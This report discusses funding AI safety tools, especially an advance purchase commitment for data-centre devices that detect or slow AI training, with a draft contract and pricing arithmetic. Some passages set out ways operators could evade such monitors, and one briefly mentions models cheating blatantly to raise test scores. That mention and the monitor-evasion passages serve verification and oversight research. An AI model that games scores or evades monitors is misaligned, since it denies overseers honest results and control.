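The Partnership on AI thinks demand comes from regulation, liability or market expectations. It wants governments to give assessors better access to AI systems and to review their procurement and funding rules. Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* summarises the procurement proposal as requiring assurance in government purchasing and funding. At the Glasgow workshop, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation as a promising way to raise demand, and 41% chose greater transparency, such as incident reporting. Fewer chose insurance. The attendees were not neutral, since many work in assurance and would gain customers from a legal requirement.

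The main risk of requiring assurance soon is that companies will buy the cheapest certificate that satisfies the rule. The Partnership on AI recognises that demand also depends on better assessors. But assessors improve partly by doing assessments, so waiting until they are all good could take a long time. Requiring assurance first for a few high-risk uses, where agencies have the resources to check the assessors' work, would limit the damage from bad certificates.

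Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, put more weight on private incentives. They want to use insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence to turn AI risks into financial risks. If every developer disclosed the same safety information, an insurer could charge a careless developer more and an investor could demand a higher return. This could work faster than legislation and reach companies that sell nothing to government. The approach works poorly when the harm falls on strangers who can't sue, because that harm never affects the company's finances. Tomei and colleagues present these mechanisms as an addition to regulation.

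IAPS's memo relies most on the state. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways want a three-year timetable for mandatory standards on serious risks, coordinated with the EU and US, and higher standards in public purchasing in the meantime. They argue that reporting rules alone would not have driven innovation in clean technology and will not do so in AI safety. With a published timetable, toolmakers would know what to develop, much as clean steel producers would under a rising quota. But AI may change a great deal in three years, and a law that names a particular test could keep companies paying for it after it has stopped being useful. The memo proposes reviewing the standards often, which makes future demand less certain.

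The memo also proposes £50 million for pull mechanisms, such as prizes and advance market commitments, and £10 million for early grants. The government has since set up its £11 million fund, but this too pays developers to create new methods, with no commitment to buy the ones that work.

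## Drafting an advance purchase of an AI safety tool

To promise to buy an AI safety tool instead of paying for its development, a funder must be able to describe the tool in a contract. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney thinks the most promising candidates are devices that verify how a data centre uses its chips. Delaney's suggestions include an advance market commitment (AMC) for a set number of devices that restrict a data centre to inference, so that it can run finished AI models but not train new ones.

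Delaney takes the idea for the device from the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2040* has the US and Chinese governments agree to delay creating superintelligence until 2040. Neither government could rely on the deal without a way to check that the other's data centres were not training a more powerful model.

### Proposals to pay for results

Delaney considers prizes and purchase commitments suitable when the funder can't predict who will succeed but can easily check whether somebody has. Verification hardware meets both conditions, but alignment doesn't, because nobody can yet specify in enough detail what a solution would look like. AI control, which means limiting the harm a misaligned model can do, lies in between. A funder could, for example, reward a team whose weak model catches a stronger model's malicious actions at a set level of reliability and within a set computing budget.

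Two online essays from 2026 are more ambitious. One proposes a prize fund of over $100 million and an AMC in which donors top up the price when AI labs buy qualifying tools. The other describes a hypothetical program that would spend a few million dollars on choosing goals, valuing them and working out the rules, then commit billions. That preparation would cost little compared with a badly written contract. Spending $2 million on drafting adds 1.6% to a $125 million commitment.

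Delaney acknowledges that paying for results has drawbacks. Teams competing for a prize have a reason to hide useful findings, so they repeat one another's work, and a small team may run out of money before it can win. Delaney suggests giving smaller awards to teams that share partial results, and combining prizes with grants.

Delaney also argues that paying later saves money. A funder whose investments double before the payment is due needs to set aside only half as much today. But as a commenter on the essay replied, the firm has to wait too. If it could have doubled its own money in that time, it will want twice the reward.

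By contrast, the UK's Alignment Project pays in advance. According to the UK AI Security Institute's announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project has £27 million and chose its first 60 grants from more than 800 applications. Even if those grants used all the money, they would average only £450,000. Reviewers judged each proposal's relevance, feasibility and team, and a researcher whose idea fails does not have to repay the grant. Grants are a sensible way to fund research when nobody can describe a successful result beforehand.

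Grants are also available for verification hardware, as *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* shows. But hardware projects can be expensive. A $30 million project would use up most of a fund the size of the Alignment Project's, and the funder would have to choose the right team at the start.

### What the device would have to do

When many racks of chips train a large model together, they have to keep exchanging updates to the model. Racks used only for inference (answering users' questions) exchange little data. A device that limits traffic between racks could therefore permit inference but make training impractically slow.

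Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this with a software prototype on four chips in two servers. Ordinary training moved 2–3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, under their proposed limit of 1 megabyte. They also tried to evade the alarm with DiLoCo, a training method in which servers exchange updates only every few hundred steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but it came in bursts large enough to set off the alarm.

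An operator could avoid the bursts by sending the updates slowly. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figures for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, give an idea of how much this would delay training. One set of updates is about 1.34 terabytes, and a training step takes roughly 10 seconds. If the racks exchange updates every 500 steps, they compute for 5,000 seconds and then have to send the data. With a limit of 10 megabytes a second, that takes

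1.34 trillion bytes ÷ 10 million bytes per second = 134,000 seconds, or about 37 hours.

Training would be about 28 times slower. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give a 100-fold slowdown as an example of a prohibitive one, which would require a limit of about 2.7 megabytes a second. They also estimate that a rack of 72 chips needs about 1.4 megabytes a second to serve users of the same model, so the limit would have to fall between those two numbers. If a new training method halved the size of the updates, no limit could slow training 100-fold without also interfering with inference.

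The estimate is rough but a good reason not to write a traffic limit into the contract. The funder should specify the result and let firms decide how to achieve it. Some might record the traffic between racks and check random samples of it, as *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes. Others might monitor the electricity supply. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a power meter for the whole facility detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

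### A draft contract

The terms below are invented, but they cover the clauses that an AMC needs.

| Clause | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Specification | On a rack of 72 chips, the device makes training a large model at least 100 times slower or detects 99% of attempts within an hour. It slows inference by at most 5%, raises at most one false alarm a year and works even if the data centre's owner tries to tamper with it |
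| Tests | 300 hidden attempts at each known way of disguising training, on racks the judges control, plus $1 million for any outside team that defeats the device |
| Judge | Five engineers with no stake in a bidder, whom the funders cannot overrule |
| Volume | 50,000 devices, enough for 3.6 million chips |
| Price | $2,500 each, with $500 held back until the device has worked for two years |
| Expiry | The device must pass by the end of 2029, and orders end in 2032 |
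| Funders | At least three, with the money locked in a separate account |

The limit on false alarms matters as much as the detection rate. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) monitored the current drawn by a single chip. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 50,000 devices would produce about 5,700 false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per device per year would give inspectors 137 a day.

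If a device catches all 300 attempts at one kind of disguise, the judges can be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of such attempts. They can't infer much about disguises they haven't thought of, so the draft includes a reward for outsiders. Kimpson also found that an operator could make the monitor miss training by secretly training a model while the inspectors recorded what permitted work looks like. The judges should therefore make those recordings on their own racks. After installation, inspectors should occasionally run a known training job to confirm that the device still detects it.

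Finding five independent judges would be hard. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* estimates that only about 15 engineers in the world work on verification full-time. Fewer than three projects have more than five full-time staff. The piece is by tomsmilton, the head of Amodo, a Sheffield company that develops verification technology. Amodo would gain from more funding, so tomsmilton has a reason to stress the shortage, but if the estimate is even roughly right, most of the best-qualified judges work for likely bidders. The funders could instead recruit cybersecurity specialists and give them time to learn the subject. The piece also suggests that the AI Security Institute review existing projects and try to disguise training as inference, which would be good practice for judging a contract.

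### Working out the price

Suppose development costs $30 million and has a 40% chance of success, and each device then costs $1,000 to make. A firm that expects to sell all 50,000 breaks even when

0.40 × 50,000 × (price − $1,000) = $30 million, which gives a price of $2,500.

The funders must set aside $125 million to buy 50,000 devices at $2,500 each, but they pay only if the device works. The chance of that is 40%, so their expected cost is $50 million. In this example, a grant would cost the same on average, because the funders would pay $30 million for development and, 40% of the time, another $50 million for devices at cost. The AMC's advantages are that the firm bears the loss if development fails and that the funders don't have to guess which firm will succeed.

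If the firm expects to sell only half the order, the calculation becomes

0.40 × 25,000 × (price − $1,000) = $30 million, which gives a price of $4,000.

If the funders end up buying all 50,000, they pay $200 million, $75 million more than if the firm had trusted them to buy the full order. A binding volume and locked money are worth having because they reduce the firm's doubts. The firm would also need $4,000 if it expected the full order but put its chance of success at 20%, so an offer of $2,500 attracts only firms that rate their chances at 40% or better. Two equally good firms that expected to split the order would also need a price of $4,000.

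Two other changes to the example affect the price:

| Case | Price per device | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Firm expects the full order | $2,500 | $125 million |
| Firm expects half the order | $4,000 | $200 million |
| Full order, but the firm must finance the $30 million for three years at 15% | about $3,280 | about $164 million |
| Full order, but a failed prototype lets the firm stop early | $2,000 | $100 million |

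In the last case, the firm spends $10 million on a prototype that has a 50% chance of working. If it works, the firm spends another $20 million with an 80% chance of success. The overall chance of success is still 40%, but the average development cost falls to $20 million because the firm abandons half of its attempts early. Paying part of the reward when the prototype works would help a small firm stay in business until the final tests, but it would not reduce the average cost further.

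### Paying before anyone has agreed to use the device

The most likely reason for a firm to doubt the order is that governments may never agree to restrict training. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an agreement, and no data centre installs the device without one. If the funders pay only for installed devices, the firm needs $4,000 per device and has an 80% chance of losing its $30 million. If they pay on delivery, the firm needs only $2,500 per device, but the funders may pay for devices that nobody uses.

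A better arrangement would split the price. The funders could pay $75 million once the device has passed its tests and the factory has made a first batch, then $1,000 for each device that data centres order. The firm still breaks even, because a 40% chance of $75 million is worth $30 million. The funders' expected cost is $40 million, compared with $50 million for buying every device regardless of demand. But most of the money works like a prize, which the firm gets even if no operator wants the device, so the tests have to be very good.

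A device with commercial uses would depend less on an agreement. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that customers want proof that they are getting the model they pay for, and compares today's AI market to the used-car market before the odometer. A device that records and checks samples might provide that proof, but one that only limits traffic can't.

### Few developers and a moving target

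The report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking agreements about AI in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. That effort has barely begun. tomsmilton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical research on verifying international AI agreements. According to *Fides*, an open-source software project, Amodo reviewed 17 engineering tasks needed for one approach, recording network traffic and recomputing parts of it, and rated most of them as not started or not on track. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that developers don't yet know whether they can make enough of the recording hardware in time.

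A promise to buy the tool can't quickly produce the engineers needed to build it. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, $30 million would employ about 33 for three years, more than twice as many as now work in the field. Grants would have to come first, to train people and pay for early prototypes. The 2029 deadline may also be too early, and a firm that expects to miss it won't start.

But a later deadline gives AI more time to change. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that traffic limits may not stop reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, or methods that retrain only a small part of a model. By 2032, the funders could be paying for a device that prevents an obsolete kind of training.

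The funders could keep the terms short by ordering 10,000 devices a year and toughening the tests for each new batch. A single price of $2,500 would then be too low, because a firm that could count on only the first 25,000 sales would want $4,000. Splitting the price largely avoids this problem. The firm recovers its development costs when it first passes the tests, so the funders can keep later orders short without ruining it.

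AI companies could help fund the purchase, since they have money and some interest in verification. But they would also be subject to it, so they could benefit from a weak test of the device. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million. Delaney thinks clear criteria and independent judges would ease concerns about prize money from AI companies' employees. Several funders and a locked account would also protect the firm if one funder lost interest, as carbon removal suppliers feared Microsoft had.

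### Safety has no tonne

A tonne of CO2 does the same damage whoever emits it, so a funder can add up tonnes from different suppliers and compare their prices. AI safety has no common unit. A device that detects hidden training and a method that makes a chatbot more honest may both reduce risk, but nobody can say how their benefits compare. So a funder has to write a separate contract for each tool and will tend to choose tools that are easy to test.

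Some alignment problems are easy enough to test. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures in small models, including deception and flattery. The agents tried to improve scores on three to five tests for each failure. The researchers kept another test hidden and rejected any method that made the model noticeably less capable. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the hidden test score. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

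The study also shows how suppliers might build a tool that does well only on the buyer's test. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes models that sometimes cheated blatantly when told to raise a score. A firm with $125 million at stake would also have a reason to cheat. Several hidden tests would make cheating harder, and holding back a fifth of the payment for two years would make it less profitable.

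But a problem that is this easy to test may not need an AMC. Chen and colleagues' agents each cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips used for training. Fixing a much larger model would cost more, but a funder with a good set of tests could pay for the agents directly. The case for an advance purchase is stronger for hardware, because somebody still has to finance a factory.

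For research without a clear test, the funder would have to rely on judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected experienced researchers' preferences between AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best AI model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human and 50% for guessing. These results suggest that funders shouldn't yet count on AI to help judge prizes, as Delaney hopes advanced AI eventually will. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the humans spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model also did little work, so both might do better with more time.

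The figure for humans is also flattering because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs for which the experts felt confident and gave clearly different scores. Disputes over whether a supplier has earned its money will often involve closer cases.

Expert panels can reduce the problem. In the same study, letting researchers discuss their disagreements and then keeping only their confident judgements raised agreement from 53% to 68%. If five judges were each right 77% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority would be right 92% of the time. But judges in a small field are likely to share mistaken assumptions, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated alignment research could convince researchers that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AI agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. A panel could make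 the same error and reward the work. Panels are therefore better suited to modest prizes for useful research than to a billion-dollar prize for solving alignment, where a wrong decision could encourage a developer to release a dangerous system.

### What a contract for difference would need

A carbon contract for difference (CCfD) relies on a market carbon price. A version for AI safety would need a market price for risk, and insurance premiums are the closest thing to one.

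Suppose a monitoring tool costs an AI company $5 million a year and cuts its liability premium by $2 million. With a strike price of $5 million, the state would pay the company the remaining $3 million. If a stricter liability law later increased the saving to $6 million, the company would pay the state $1 million.

The saving is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the company would have paid without the tool. Premiums also change with competition between insurers, so the state's bill could rise because insurance had become cheaper, even if AI was no safer. And premiums leave out harm for which the company isn't liable. Forecasters could estimate the risk of that harm, but the company would save nothing when the risk fell, so their estimate would not be a price.

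A government would first have to make AI developers pay for the risks they create, just as the EU had to create its carbon price by law. It could do this through compulsory insurance or a fee based on test results. Without such a rule, the company in the example might save nothing on its premium. The state would then pay the full $5 million a year, and the contract would be an ordinary subsidy.
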